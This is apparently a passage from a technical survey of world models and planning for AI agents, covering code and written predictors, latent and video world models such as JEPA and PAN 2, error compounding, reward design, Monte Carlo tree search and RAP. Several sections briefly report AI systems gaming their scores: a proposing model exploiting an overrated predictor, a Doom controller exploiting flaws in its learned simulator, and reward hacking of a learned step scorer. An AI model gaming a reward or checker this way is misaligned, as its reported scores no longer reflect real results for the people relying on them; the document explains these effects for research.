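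Claude Fable 5 scored 99.2% this way, compared with 58.7% in Claude Code, a general coding tool. In Claude Code it could also write notes and run programs, so this comparison doesn't show whether code is better than words. Zeng and colleagues tested that separately on the ten hardest games, using Claude Opus 4.8:

| Version | Score |
|---|---|
| Full system | 72.9% |
| No replay of past actions | 62.3% |
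| No search inside the program | 59.2% |
| Written notes in place of the program | 58.8% |
| No check of predictions during a plan | 52.4% |

In the last two rows, an agent that kept following its program's plans after a prediction had failed did worse than one with no program, though ten games is a small sample. In one game, the player had to refuel at stations that worked only once. Without the check, the agent assumed it could reuse them, took 42 more actions after its first wrong prediction, and ran out of energy at an empty station.

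### How the errors differ

Errors in written predictions tend to build up. If each prediction is right 90% of the time and the errors are independent, all ten steps of a ten-step rollout are right only 35% of the time, and the text doesn't mark the step where it went wrong. Chae and colleagues examined 50 of their predictor's mistakes. In 42% of them, the prediction included things that shouldn't be on the page, such as products the store didn't sell. In another 24%, the prediction was true but too vague to be useful.

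The problem gets worse when an agent learns to seek favorable predictions. In *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) used a language model to predict how much a proposed change would improve another model's training. A real test could take 45 GPU-hours, so they trained the proposing model mostly on predicted gains. The proposing model learned to make proposals that the predictor overrated. When the predictor's evidence stayed fixed, its rankings eventually became worse than chance. The researchers largely prevented this by regularly running some of the top-rated proposals and adding the real results to the predictor's prompt.

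A program applies a rule the same way every time. In a maze game, Schema's agent learned early on that a player on ice slides until something stops it. About 25,000 actions later, it used that rule to plan a 38-action route through a new room, and every prediction was correct. A program applies a wrong rule just as consistently, and replaying old records exposes the error only if they include a case that the rule gets wrong. For example, if the player has never returned to a refueling station, the records fit a station that works once as well as one that works every time. *VisualPatchWorld* (2026) notes that sparse records often leave the true mechanism undetermined.

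Predicting in words and predicting in code call the language model at different times. WebDreamer makes new model calls at every step, and on shopping tasks it took about twice as long as the reactive agent even though it looked only one step ahead. For games with hidden information, Lehrach and colleagues needed between about 4 and 500 calls to get a program, but could then run it thousands of times without the language model. On a set of text games with hidden rules, Schema cost more than a basic agent on the early levels and less on later ones. Overall, it cost $3.40 per completed level, compared with $4.00 for the basic agent.

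Predicting in words still works in far more situations than predicting in code. A model that has never seen a store's database can predict that clicking "Electronics" will bring up a list of devices with prices, which may be all the agent needs to know. To make the same prediction, a program would need some way to represent the store's stock.

### Plans that fail without an error message

A world model can detect a bad consequence only if its states can represent it. *SIMMER* (Lu, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) tests this in a simulated kitchen with 77 actions, 262 objects and rules in the style of PDDL. A program runs each plan line by line and checks for two types of failure. An immediate failure is an action whose preconditions don't hold, such as grabbing an egg while holding a bowl, because grabbing requires empty hands. A latent failure doesn't stop the plan. For example, if a cook slices raw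 chicken on a board, cooks the chicken, and then cuts salad vegetables on the unwashed board, every action succeeds but the salad is unsafe. *SIMMER* detects this because its states track contamination as it spreads from the chicken to the board to the vegetables.

Six language models wrote plans for 100 recipes. The best, Gemini 3 Flash, produced 17 plans without a failure, and GPT-5.4 produced 13. More than half of GPT-5.4's plans had a latent failure. Newer models may do better. LLM+P produced no valid plans, and the system by Hao and colleagues, which prompts one model as both predictor and planner, stopped after two or three steps.

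When GPT-5.4 saw the updated state of the kitchen after every action, immediate failures fell from 1.75 per plan to 0.06, but latent failures rose from 1.11 to 1.98. A contaminated board doesn't produce an error message, and the extra actions gave the model more chances to contaminate something.

Prediction before each action worked better. When the researchers prompted GPT-5.4 to write down what the action would change, check for hazards, and revise the action if necessary, the number of plans without failures rose from 13 to 54. Tracking the state without the hazard check cut immediate failures to 0.69 per plan but left latent ones at 1.13, while the hazard check alone cut latent failures to 0.55. The model probably left contamination out of its written states until it was prompted to look for hazards. SIMMER can also miss hazards. GPT-5.4 drafted its rules and people corrected them, so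 a plan that passes can still fail in a way that no rule covers.

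## Predicting consequences in learned states and video

A written state contains only what somebody thought to write down. A few facts are enough for Blocksworld, but not for pouring water. When Ana's robot fills her cup from a jug, whether the water spills depends on the angle of the jug, how fast that angle is changing, how full the cup is, and how firmly the gripper holds the handle. "The jug is tilted over the cup" can be true whether or not the water spills. Adding numbers helps only a little, because moving water has no short description and nobody has listed the quantities that matter for every object in a kitchen.

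A camera image captures much of this detail, but it isn't a state either, because one picture doesn't show how fast the water is moving or what is behind the cupboard door. A 1280 × 720 color image also contains about 2.8 million numbers, most of which make no difference to the pour. So researchers train networks to compress observations into a much shorter list of numbers, the *latent state*, and to predict how that list changes. Each number's meaning emerges during training and depends on what the training rewards and penalizes, which differs between the main designs.

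### Encoder, transition and decoder

Oh (2026), in *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI*, describes a typical latent world model with four parts. With o for the observation and z for the latent state, they are:

- A recurrent state, h_t = H(h_{t−1}, z_{t−1}, a_{t−1}), which carries information forward from earlier steps.
- An encoder, z_t ~ q(z_t|h_t,o_t), which compresses the current observation.
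- A transition, ẑ_t ~ p(ẑ_t|h_t), which predicts the latent state without the observation.
- A decoder, ô_t ~ p(ô_t|h_t,z_t), which turns a latent state back into an observation.

To imagine a pour, the robot encodes one camera frame. It picks an action, such as tilting the jug two degrees further, updates h with that action, and samples the next latent state from the transition. Repeating the last two steps produces a rollout without new camera images. Sampling again from the same start can produce a different future, so the model can represent uncertainty about whether the water will spill.

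The recurrent state can hold information that the current image doesn't show, such as the location of a cup behind a closed door. It partly serves as a belief, although it isn't guaranteed to follow the belief update. The rollout doesn't need the decoder. The decoder lets people inspect the model's predictions and allows them to be compared with real observations during training.

### States that serve a reward

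David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber brought the idea into modern deep learning with a 2018 paper, also titled *World Models*. They trained an encoder to compress video-game frames, then a recurrent network to predict the next compressed frame, and then a very small controller to choose actions. Only the controller learned from the game's score. In one experiment, the controller trained entirely in a simulation generated by the recurrent network, then played the real game.

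DeepMind's MuZero gives rewards a much larger role. For each imagined move, it predicts the next latent state, the immediate reward, how well the game will go from there, and which moves look promising. Training penalizes errors in the last three and doesn't require the model to reconstruct the board. The survey *World Models* reports that MuZero achieved superhuman performance in several domains without being given the rules. But the latent state may omit anything that didn't affect the reward. If Ana's robot learned this way while fetching cups, its states might leave out the flowers, and it would need more training before it could water them.

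The Dreamer programs, by Danijar Hafner and colleagues, train the latent state to reconstruct the image as well as predict the reward. They then improve a policy on imagined rollouts. The 2023 version used the same settings across many kinds of tasks. Dreamer 4, from 2025, learned to collect diamonds in Minecraft from recorded play, without practicing in the game.

### Predicting embeddings

Reconstruction takes in everything the camera saw. In a 2022 position paper, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, proposed predicting only a learned summary of the next observation, called an *embedding*. He named the design a joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (2026) gives the reasoning: a model that predicts pixels has to spend capacity on texture and lighting that may not matter for any decision. With actions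 included, the training loss is

L = d(pred(enc(o_t), a_t), enc(o_{t+1}))

Here enc is the encoder, pred is the transition, and d measures the distance between the predicted embedding and the embedding of what happened.

This loss has a trivial solution. As *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out, if the encoder maps every observation to zero, every prediction is perfect but the embeddings are useless. Researchers can prevent this problem, called *collapse*, by computing the target with a slowly updated copy of the encoder, adding a loss term that keeps the embeddings informative, or using a pretrained encoder and keeping it fixed.

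In *V-JEPA 2*, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), including LeCun, tested the approach at scale. They hid parts of more than a million hours of internet video and trained a network to predict the embeddings of the missing parts. A slowly updated encoder produced the target embeddings. This stage involved no actions, so it didn't yet produce a world model. They then froze the encoder and trained a transition network on less than 62 hours of robot video, including the robot's actions. Given a picture of the goal, the system searched for actions whose predicted outcome had an embedding close to the goal's. It picked up and placed objects with robot arms in two labs that had supplied none of the training data.

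### Should a prediction be something people can see?

Xing, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critiques of World Models*, whose coauthors include Zhiting Hu of LAW, argued for keeping the decoder in the training loop. Their group in Abu Dhabi then built *PAN* (2025), which trains on

L = d(dec(pred(enc(o_t), a_t)), o_{t+1})

The only structural change from the JEPA loss is that the model decodes its prediction and compares it with the next observation itself.

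Assran and colleagues object that much of an observation is unpredictable, such as the exact position of each blade of grass in a field, so a pixel-based loss emphasizes details that no model could get right. They also suspect that generating video takes so much computation that researchers have mostly judged video models by how the footage looks and not by how well a robot can plan with them. *Delta-JEPA* (2026) adds that planning depends on predicting how the results of different actions differ, which doesn't require photorealism.

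*PAN* counters that a loss on embeddings allows collapse, and that preventing it complicates training without tying the states to anything observable. An embedding may also discard a detail that turns out to matter, an error that would show up if the model had to reconstruct the scene. To handle unpredictable details, *PAN* predicts each stretch of video from a partly noisy version of the previous one. The noise hides fine texture, so training concentrates on what persists. animajumdar makes a practical argument in *Should we predict pixels for world models in robotics?*, noting that many robot policies take camera images as input, so testing them in simulation requires complete images.

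Collapse seems manageable, since a robot couldn't have planned with V-JEPA 2 if the model's embeddings had all been the same. It still makes training harder to monitor. *Understanding Early Collapse in Predictive World-Model Pretraining* describes a phase in which the prediction loss falls quickly while the embeddings remain useless. The objection that embeddings lose detail is stronger, but it also applies to reconstruction. A hairline crack in Ana's cup covers very few pixels, so missing it barely increases a pixel-based loss, even though the crack determines whether the cup leaks. Some researchers combine the two approaches, as in *Var-JEPA* (2026), which predicts embeddings and reconstructs observations under a single objective.

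The PAN team's benchmark, *World Reasoning Arena* (2026), compares the designs by how much they improve decisions. A vision-language model, which reads images and text, proposes actions for a robot. A world model predicts the result of each action, and the vision-language model uses the predictions to choose one. The table shows how each world model changed the success rate, in percentage points. Cosmos is a family of video-generating models from NVIDIA.

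| World model | Household tasks (15) | Tabletop tasks (47) |
|---|---|---|
| PAN | +26.7 | +23.4 |
| V-JEPA 2 | −6.7 | +10.6 |
| Cosmos 1 | +6.7 | −2.1 |
| Cosmos 2 | 0 | +4.3 |

On the household tasks, PAN's gain was four tasks and V-JEPA 2's loss was one. The team also had to adapt V-JEPA 2 to accept actions in words, and gave it edited pictures as goals, which may have put it at a disadvantage. Cosmos generates observations as PAN does, but helped no more than V-JEPA 2 overall, so generating observations can't alone explain PAN's advantage. PAN's language model, or its training on video matched with actions, may explain more of it.

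### How PAN 2 works

The team's next system, released in November 2026, splits the state into a part in words and a part in learned numbers. Chen, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *PAN 2*, write the whole prediction as

p(o_{t+1}|o_t,a_t) = Σ p_h(ŝ_t|o_t) p_f(ŝ_{t+1}|ŝ_t,a_t) p_g(o_{t+1}|ŝ_{t+1})

The three factors are the encoder, the transition and the decoder, and the sum runs over the possible states before and after the action. The observation o_t is a text description, optionally with an image, and the action is an instruction in words. The prediction o_{t+1} is a video.

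An existing language model, Kimi-K3, first writes the next *conceptual state*, a structured description that lists the people and objects in the scene and then timed events, each with its effects, actions and camera movement. A *diffusion model*, a network that starts from random noise and removes it in steps, then produces the *perceptual state*, a compressed video that fits the description and the starting image. A decoder turns the compressed video into footage. In a surfing scene, the language model writes when the surfer stands up and which way they turn, and the diffusion model generates the motion of the wave and the body.

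Chen and colleagues trained the 29-billion-parameter diffusion model from scratch, beginning with about 700 million video clips, each labeled with a description in the format that Kimi-K3 uses. They didn't train Kimi-K3, so no training loss compared its predictions with what happened next. Even the diffusion model's main loss compares compressed videos rather than pixels, though a fixed decoder can always turn those into viewable video. PAN 2 is therefore closer to JEPA than the argument between the two camps suggests.

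### How well it simulates

The main test used 300 cases, each with a starting situation and an action. It covered six properties that a simulation should have:

| Property | Example | PAN 2 | Range over six models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical consistency | A dropped egg speeds up and cracks | 76.9% | 46.4–78.9% |
| Causal coherence | Someone unfolds a stool before using it to reach a jar | 81.6% | 55.3–86.0% |
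| Entity persistence | A jar is still there when the cupboard opens again | 90.4% | 65.9–96.8% |
| Constraint satisfaction | An unplugged lamp stays off | 83.1% | 55.9–85.9% |
| Viewpoint invariance | Turning the camera doesn't move the furniture | 78.0% | 43.0–79.6% |
| Objective dynamism | Other people in a café keep moving | 93.3% | 76.9–93.9% |
| Overall | | 84.5% | 61.3–87.2% |

Most of these scores come from an automated judge, the vision-language model Qwen3.8-27B, which answered yes-or-no questions about each video. For questions about viewpoint, a separate program estimated the camera's path. Chen and colleagues compared the judge's scores with those of human annotators and found a rank correlation of about 0.46 for single actions and 0.62 for longer plans, where 1 would mean the same ordering. The annotators agreed with each other about 80% of the time. This agreement is good enough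 to distinguish a score of 61% from one of 84%, but not scores two or three points apart. The scores are also only a proxy. Chen and colleagues write that a world model would ideally be judged by how much it improves an agent's decisions, which they didn't measure.

They also tested longer simulations with 100 household plans of three to six steps, such as turning right, picking up a hammer, turning back and putting the hammer in a box. Each model simulated every plan twice, once from an image with text and once from text alone. The judge checked every step separately, since a video can show the hammer in the box without showing anyone put it there. PAN 2 completed 75.1% of the steps but only 34.0% of the whole plans. MiniMax-H3, a video generator, completed the same share of steps and 32.5% of the plans. The difference in completed plans is within the margin of error.

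Removing the language model had a dramatic effect:

| Input to the diffusion model | Six properties | Steps | Whole plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bare instruction, with no language model | 45.1% | 8.7% | 0% |
| The language model only converts the format | 78.2% | 70.7% | 27.8% |
| The language model also reasons about what will happen | 84.5% | 75.1% | 34.0% |

Most of the improvement came from converting bare instructions into the detailed, structured descriptions the diffusion model had trained on. The model had seen almost nothing like a bare instruction, so the 0% partly measures that mismatch and doesn't show that video models in general can't simulate a plan. Reasoning about consequences added another 6.2 points for whole plans. When Chen and colleagues replaced Kimi-K3 with each of two other language models, one of them GPT-6 Astra, and kept the same diffusion model, PAN 2 completed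 38.3% and 43.2% of the plans.

The diffusion model also matters. When PAN 2 kept the same written states but used only about 4% of the usual noise-removal steps, it completed 9.1% of plan steps and no whole plans.

### How errors compound

Errors build up in these simulations as they do in written predictions. If errors are independent and each step is right with probability p, all n steps are right with probability p^n. Over ten steps, cutting the error per step from 5% to 1% raises the chance that every step is right from 0.95^10 ≈ 60% to 0.99^10 ≈ 90%.

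PAN 2's plans average 4.56 steps, so independent errors would give about 0.751^4.56 = 0.27, or 27% of plans completed. The real figure was 34.0%. The difference suggests that failures cluster, with several steps going wrong in some simulations and none in others. Chen and colleagues fitted a curve to the six models that allows for this:

F = S^1.67 e^(−2.49(1−S))

S is the share of steps completed, and F is the share of whole plans completed. The curve gives F = 33% at S = 0.751 and F = 65% at S = 0.90, where independent errors would give 62%. When S is close to 1, each percentage point of step failures lowers F by about 4.2 points (1.67 + 2.49), slightly less than the 4.56 points for independent errors.

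The curve's almost perfect fit to the six models is weaker evidence than it looks, because S and F come from the same verdicts by the same judge. Chen and colleagues say the curve largely reflects their plan lengths and the way failures cluster. It doesn't show how models would do on longer plans. If each step succeeded 75.1% of the time and errors were independent, a ten-step plan would succeed about 6% of the time.

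*World Reasoning Arena* tested how eight models' simulations degrade over longer sequences by giving them the same nine rounds of actions. The visual consistency of WAN 2.1, a video generator, fell from about 90% to 30%. PAN didn't start with the highest score, but its score declined much more slowly and was the highest after the third round.

A plan can succeed despite some errors. Chen and colleagues describe an agent that cooked pasta over 19 actions in a kitchen simulated by PAN 2. The tiles changed between clips, and a two-burner stove became a four-burner one, but a separate text memory kept track of where things were, and the agent finished the task. When the tap filled a frying pan that was in the way, the agent moved the pan and tried again. The formula p^n assumes that one mistake makes the whole sequence fail, which is too pessimistic when mistakes are harmless or the agent can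 recover. However, the pasta task is a single case, and it was carried out only in simulation.

### When the planner exploits the model

In compounding, a rollout encounters the model's errors by accident. A planner or learning algorithm can also select for those errors, as did the language model that learned to propose training changes its predictor overrated. This is called *model exploitation*. Ha and Schmidhuber observed it in the experiment where their controller practiced inside a learned version of a game.

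The game was a version of Doom in which monsters throw fireballs across a room and the player scores by staying alive. Inside the learned version, the controller found ways of moving that kept the monsters from firing. When a fireball began to form, the controller could sometimes make it disappear by moving in a particular way. Neither trick worked in the real game. The controller also had access to the predicting network's internal state, which probably made flaws in the learned version easier to find.

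To fix this, they made the learned game more random by raising a setting called the temperature, which spreads probability over more of the possible next states. At a very low temperature, the controller survived for about 2,100 time steps in the learned game but only about 190 in the real one, slightly worse than moving at random. At a temperature of 1.15, tricks that depended on one exact prediction no longer worked, and the controller survived for about 920 steps in the learned game and 1,090 in the real one. At 1.30, the learned game was so hard that the controller learned less from it and survived for only about 750 steps in the real one.

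PAN 2's results don't show how well it would resist exploitation. All 100 household plans were supposed to succeed, so a simulator that let any plan succeed would get a perfect score. The constraint cases, such as the unplugged lamp, test whether PAN 2 blocks impossible results, but they weren't chosen by an optimizer searching for weak spots. Chen and colleagues leave simulated failure to future work because it requires more accurate models. They also recommend keeping the world model separate from the agent, since training them together may teach the model to predict whatever makes the agent's plans work.

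## Goals, rewards and the search through imagined futures

To get Ana her cup, the robot needs a reward as well as a world model, even if the model is perfect. It could use the model, T(s'|s,a), to predict what happens if it opens the cupboard or the dishwasher, but it needs the reward to determine which outcome is better. The robot also has to compare whole courses of action, because the best first move often depends on what it can do afterwards.

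### Expected return

The *return* of a course of action is the sum of its discounted rewards. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives five steps from now counts as 10 × 0.9^5 = 5.9. The robot can't know the return in advance, because it doesn't know the true state and its actions may have several possible results. It can compute an average over the possibilities, the *expected return*:

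J(π) = E[Σ_t γ^t R(s_t,a_t)]

Here π is a policy, and E is the probability-weighted average over the states the belief allows and the results the world model predicts. Planning is a search for a policy with a high J.

After one empty glance into the cupboard, the robot's belief is 0.32 for the cupboard and 0.68 for the dishwasher. A thorough search of the cupboard costs 1. A thorough search of the dishwasher costs 3, because both racks have to come out. Neither search ever misses the cup, so the robot will find it in the end, and the two orders differ only in their average cost (the probabilities have a third decimal here to avoid a rounding error):

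- Cupboard first: 1 + 0.682 × 3 = 3.05
- Dishwasher first: 3 + 0.318 × 1 = 3.32

The robot should start with the cupboard, even though the cup is probably in the dishwasher, because the cupboard has the higher probability of success per unit of cost, 0.318 compared with 0.682/3 = 0.227 for the dishwasher. With these costs, the robot should check the cupboard first whenever the probability that the cup is there is above 0.25. If the robot glanced a second time and again saw no cup, that probability would fall to about 0.09, and the robot should then start with the dishwasher.

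"Search the cupboard, then the dishwasher if the cup isn't there" is a policy, because the second action depends on what the robot sees. A fixed plan to search both places would incur a penalty of 4 every time.

The same ratio gives the best order for any number of places, as long as each search takes a fixed amount of effort. Once the robot has to walk between rooms, the effort depends on where it was before, and the ratio no longer guarantees the best order. Ten places can be searched in 3,628,800 different orders, too many to imagine one by one.

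### Where rewards come from

In the cup example, a person wrote the reward by choosing the numbers 1 and 3. Hand-written rewards work well when somebody can state exactly what counts as success. In Blocksworld the goal is a list of facts, so a few lines of code can count how many are true. It's much harder to express "hand Ana the cup gently" in joint angles and grip forces, and Hu and Shu note that rewards for physical robots typically require expert knowledge.

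They suggest that a language model could translate a plain description of the task into a reward after seeing a few examples. The early attempts they cite include *Reward Design with Language Models* (Kwon and colleagues, 2023) and Eureka (2023), in which a language model writes the reward as code. A person can read such code before the robot runs it, though the behavior it will encourage may not be obvious.

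A language model's own confidence can also serve as the reward. Hao and colleagues describe three ways to measure it:

- *Likelihood of the action.* The reward is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to writing this action next.
- *Confidence in the state.* The model answers the same sub-question several times, and the reward is the share of the most common answer. If 7 of 10 answers agree, the reward is 0.7.
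- *Self-evaluation.* The prompt asks whether the reasoning step is correct, and the reward is the probability that the next word is "Yes".

These measures take little design work and apply to many kinds of problem, but they reflect the model's own estimate of what is plausible. If a model makes the same arithmetic error in nine samples out of ten, the wrong answer gets a confidence of 0.9.

A check from outside the model avoids this. The survey *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes *outcome rewards*, which score only a finished answer, from *process rewards*, which score the steps on the way. Whether a program passes its tests is a fairly reliable outcome reward, but it gives no guidance until the program is complete. Process rewards give guidance earlier, but they usually come from a trained network that can be wrong. The survey also notes that a reward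 used in training permanently changes the network, while a reward used in search guides the choices for one problem and leaves the network unchanged.

### When the reward is wrong

Suppose the robot earns 10 points for putting Ana's cup in her hand, minus a penalty for the effort it takes. The cup is in the dishwasher, which nobody has run. The world model correctly predicts that the cup will be dirty, the planner finds the way to deliver it with the smallest penalty, and Ana gets a dirty cup. The robot doesn't rinse it because that would increase the penalty without earning any more points. A better world model or more planning wouldn't help, because the robot has already found the plan with the highest score. In model exploitation, by contrast, the predicted outcome is false.

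Other rewards score the goal state correctly but mislead the agent on the way there. Suppose red, blue and orange blocks all stand on the table, and the goal is to have red on blue and orange on red. Stacking orange on red or red on blue takes two moves and meets one condition, so a reward that counts conditions scores both openings equally. But if the agent stacks orange on red first, the hand can't pick up red, because orange is on top of it. The agent has to remove orange again, which lowers the count to zero. Hao and colleagues show a chain of thought that failed this way because its first two moves met one condition but blocked the other.

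Searching further ahead fixes this fault. An agent that looks four moves ahead finds that it can meet both conditions only by stacking red on blue first. But searching further cannot fix the reward for the dirty cup, because the goal itself is faulty.

Learned rewards can also be exploited. *DeepSeek-R1*, a 2025 report on a reasoning model, describes an unsuccessful attempt to use a trained network to score each reasoning step. It concludes that this inevitably leads to *reward hacking*, in which the model in training finds ways to raise its score without reasoning better. A planner can exploit a learned scorer even when no model is being trained, just as it can exploit a flawed world model.

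Hu and Shu acknowledge that social norms can also drive behavior, but norms are hard to write as rewards. A designer could try to express a norm as a penalty, such as 5 points for opening Ana's desk drawer. The robot will then usually look elsewhere for the cup, but it will still open the drawer when it predicts that doing so will gain it more than 5 points. Ana probably doesn't think of her privacy as something to exchange for reward. The designer could instead remove the action from the robot's options. The planner then can't violate the norm for a higher reward, but somebody has to write in the exceptions, such as Ana asking the robot to fetch something from the drawer.

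### Monte Carlo tree search

An agent with five legal moves at each step has 5^6 = 15,625 possible sequences of six moves. A small program could check all of them in a moment, but a language model that takes a second per prediction would need hours. *Monte Carlo tree search* (MCTS) makes a limited number of predictions, mostly for sequences that look promising, and occasionally tries others. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, used MCTS.

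The method builds a tree in which each node is a state and each branch is an action. For every action it keeps a visit count and a value Q, an estimate of the future reward after taking that action. It repeats four phases until it has used up its budget:

1. *Selection.* Start from the current state and follow the branches with the highest scores until reaching a state that the tree hasn't yet expanded.
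2. *Expansion.* Propose several actions in that state, and use the world model to predict where each one leads.
3. *Simulation.* Continue from one of the new states, choosing actions by some quick rule, until the rollout reaches an end state or a depth limit.
4. *Backpropagation.* Go back up the path and update the value and visit count of every action on it, using the rewards from the rollout.

The score in the first phase usually comes from a formula named UCT, for Upper Confidence bounds applied to Trees:

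UCT(s,a) = Q(s,a) + w √(ln N(s) / N(s,a))

N(s) is the number of earlier visits to state s, and N(s,a) is the number of those visits followed by action a. The first term favors actions that have done well so far. The second favors actions that the search has rarely tried, whose Q may be very inaccurate. The weight w balances the two terms.

Suppose the search has visited a state 10 times. One action has a Q of 0.6 after 8 visits, and another has a Q of 0.4 after 2. With w = 1, their scores are

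0.6 + √(ln 10 / 8) = 1.14

0.4 + √(ln 10 / 2) = 1.47

So the search picks the action that looks worse. Each visit shrinks that action's bonus, so if its Q stays at 0.4, the search will pick it three times in a row and then return to the first action. If one of those rollouts finds a solution, the action's Q rises and the search keeps exploring below it.

With the weight w below about 0.37, the search would have chosen the first action straight away. The weight has to suit the size of the rewards. If Q ran from 0 to 100, a w of 1 would produce almost no exploration.

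### RAP, a language model searching its own predictions

Hao and colleagues applied MCTS to language models in 2023, in a system called Reasoning via Planning (RAP). Most of their experiments used LLaMA-33B, an open model from Meta that is very weak by current standards.

In Blocksworld, a program lists the moves that the rules allow in the current state. For each move, the language model writes what changes, for instance that the hand was empty and now holds the brown block. The system then adds the new facts to the state and deletes those that are no longer true. The reward combines the likelihood of the action with the number of goal conditions the predicted state meets, and meeting all of them adds a very large bonus. After the last iteration, RAP returns the path with the highest reward.

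Keeping explicit states also lets the language model rate the next move from only the current state and the goal, as if the problem started there. The last moves of a long problem are therefore like a short problem, which a weak model handles much better.

The test set had 30 problems that take at least two moves, 57 that take four and 114 that take six, with at most five blocks. These are the shares that each method solved:

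| Method | 2 moves | 4 moves | 6 moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 0.17 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| Chain of thought, best of 10 plans | 0.23 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| Chain of thought with GPT-4 | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.40 |
| RAP, 10 iterations | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.26 |
| RAP, 20 iterations | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.42 |

The second row counts a problem as solved if any of ten plans works, so extra attempts alone don't explain RAP's advantage. With 20 iterations, RAP solved 64% of all problems, compared with about 48% for the much stronger GPT-4 without search. Most of that lead came from the shorter problems. Doubling the iterations barely changed RAP's success rate on four-move problems but added 16 percentage points on six-move ones.

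Hao and colleagues also ran RAP with Llama 2 70B on the full set of 602 problems, which take up to twelve moves. With ten iterations and randomly chosen worked examples, RAP solved 51% of the problems and chain of thought solved 5%. Using worked examples with the same number of moves as the problem, which hints at the length of the plan, raised these figures to 65% and 8%. On twelve-move problems, it raised RAP's success rate from 9% to 32%.

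On the GSM8K math problems, where each action is a sub-question, the reward combines the confidence in the answer with the model's rating of whether the sub-question is useful. LLaMA-33B solved 29.4% of the problems with chain of thought. *Self-consistency*, which samples several chains of thought and takes the most common final answer, raised that to 46.8% with ten chains. RAP with ten iterations solved 48.6%, or 51.6% when it also combined the answers from its paths. The fairest comparison is between the two methods that combine answers, where RAP led by 4.8 points.

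PrOntoQA consists of small logic puzzles, such as deciding from a list of rules whether Sally is bony. The state is the fact being considered, for example "Sally is a butterfly", and the action is a choice of rule. Given the rule that butterflies are lepidopterans, the world model generates the next state, "Sally is a lepidopteran". The reward is based on how the model evaluates its own step. On 500 puzzles that needed three to five steps, RAP gave the right answer 94.2% of the time, compared with 87.8% for chain of thought and 89.8% for self-consistency. It gave a fully correct proof 78.8% of the time, compared with 64.8% for chain of thought. The larger gain on proofs makes sense, because a true-or-false answer can be right by luck.

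### How much came from the language model's predictions?

Hao and colleagues presented RAP as a remedy for language models' lack of an internal world model. In Blocksworld, however, the search also had help that chain of thought lacked. A program listed the legal moves, so the search could not propose an illegal one, whereas with chain of thought the model had to apply the written rules itself. A hand-written reward also counted the goal conditions met, so the search could recognize a solution as soon as it predicted one.

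An ablation on Blocksworld shows how much the rewards mattered:

| Reward | Success |
|---|---|
| Likelihood, goal conditions and self-evaluation | 0.91 |
| Likelihood and goal conditions | 0.88 |
| Likelihood only | 0.46 |
| Goal conditions only | 0.21 |
| Self-evaluation only | 0.14 |
| None | 0.02 |

With no reward, the system solved almost nothing, even though it still had legal moves and predicted states. With the language model's likelihood as the only reward, it solved 46%. This is the best evidence here that the language model itself contributes, though much of that contribution comes from rating which move is natural. Adding the hand-written count nearly doubled the result.

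None of these versions isolates the effect of the predictions. To isolate it, Hao and colleagues would have needed to replace the language model's predicted states with exact ones, which a simulator with the PDDL rules could have produced, or to let the model propose its own moves. The experiment shows that search and a good reward can turn a weak model into a decent planner, but it is much weaker evidence that the language model needed to be the world model.

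GSM8K and PrOntoQA are better tests of that, because the language model answered the sub-questions in GSM8K, drew the conclusions in PrOntoQA, and supplied the rewards in both. RAP did better than self-consistency on both, but only by about 5 points, much less than in Blocksworld. The tasks also differ in other ways, so the outside help may not fully explain the difference.

The best reward also depends on the task. On the first 300 GSM8K problems, adding self-evaluation to the state-confidence reward raised accuracy from 49.0% to 50.3%, while adding likelihood lowered it to 44.3%. Hao and colleagues suggest that likelihood works in Blocksworld because every move is a short phrase in a fixed pattern. A step in a math problem is a free-form sentence, and its probability depends partly on unimportant word choices. Self-evaluation works better on math than in Blocksworld, perhaps because it's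 easier to notice a calculation error than to judge whether moving a block will help four moves later.

### What the search costs

A chain of thought takes one call to the language model. Suppose a search considers three actions at each of five steps, with one call to propose each action, one to predict its result and one to score it. The first iteration then takes 45 calls, and ten iterations take up to 450.

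*Deliberate Reasoning in Language Models as Structure-Aware Planning* (2024) compares how much computation several methods use on GSM8K with Llama 3 8B. Tree of Thoughts is another search method from 2023, in which each node is a partial line of reasoning. SWAP, the paper's own method, fine-tunes the model on good solutions and doesn't simulate every path to its end.

| Method | Tokens per problem | Accuracy |
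|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought, four examples | 150 | 77.6% |
| Self-consistency, 32 chains | 5,200 | 87.3% |
| Tree of Thoughts | 10,800 | 83.0% |
| RAP | 18,600 | 86.2% |
| SWAP without search | 310 | 80.1% |
| SWAP | 12,400 | 92.6% |

Here simple voting did slightly better than RAP with less than a third of the tokens. Hao and colleagues had found RAP ahead at every budget they tried, but they counted one search iteration as equal to one sampled chain, which uses far less computation. SWAP's result shows that search can beat voting after suitable training. Its search added 12.5 points and used 40 times as many tokens.

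Part of the difficulty is the quality of the scores. In *When is Tree Search Useful for LLM Planning?*, Chen, White and colleagues (2024) measured how accurate a judge has to be before tree search is worthwhile. A small model wrote database queries or short math programs. To simulate judges of different quality, the researchers scored each candidate against the right answer and inverted some of the scores at random. Tree search did worse than writing several complete programs and keeping the highest-scoring one when the judge was right 80% of the time or less, but did better when the judge was right 90% of the time.

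Real judges mostly fell short of the 90% threshold. Given a correct and an incorrect program, GPT-4-Turbo rated the correct one higher about 76% of the time for database queries and 94% for math. With language models as judges, tree search was at least 10 to 20 times slower than the simpler methods and performed almost no better. Newer models are probably better judges, so the threshold is more useful today than the scores from 2024.

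Even a perfect judge can fail to guide the search. Chen and colleagues examined 25 database problems that were solved by repeatedly correcting a whole query but not by tree search. In 12 of them, tree search chose the wrong partial query from several with the same score. Early in the search, every partial query could score zero because none had yet led to a correct result.

More computation doesn't necessarily overcome inaccurate scores. *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) compares search guided by a trained scorer with independent sampling of complete solutions. The search found a correct solution more often than sampling when both methods produced few solutions, but less often when they produced many. Its disadvantage was larger on hard problems and on problems unlike those in the scorer's training. This is probably because the search discards every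 continuation of a step that the scorer underrates, while independent sampling can still reach a correct solution through that step.

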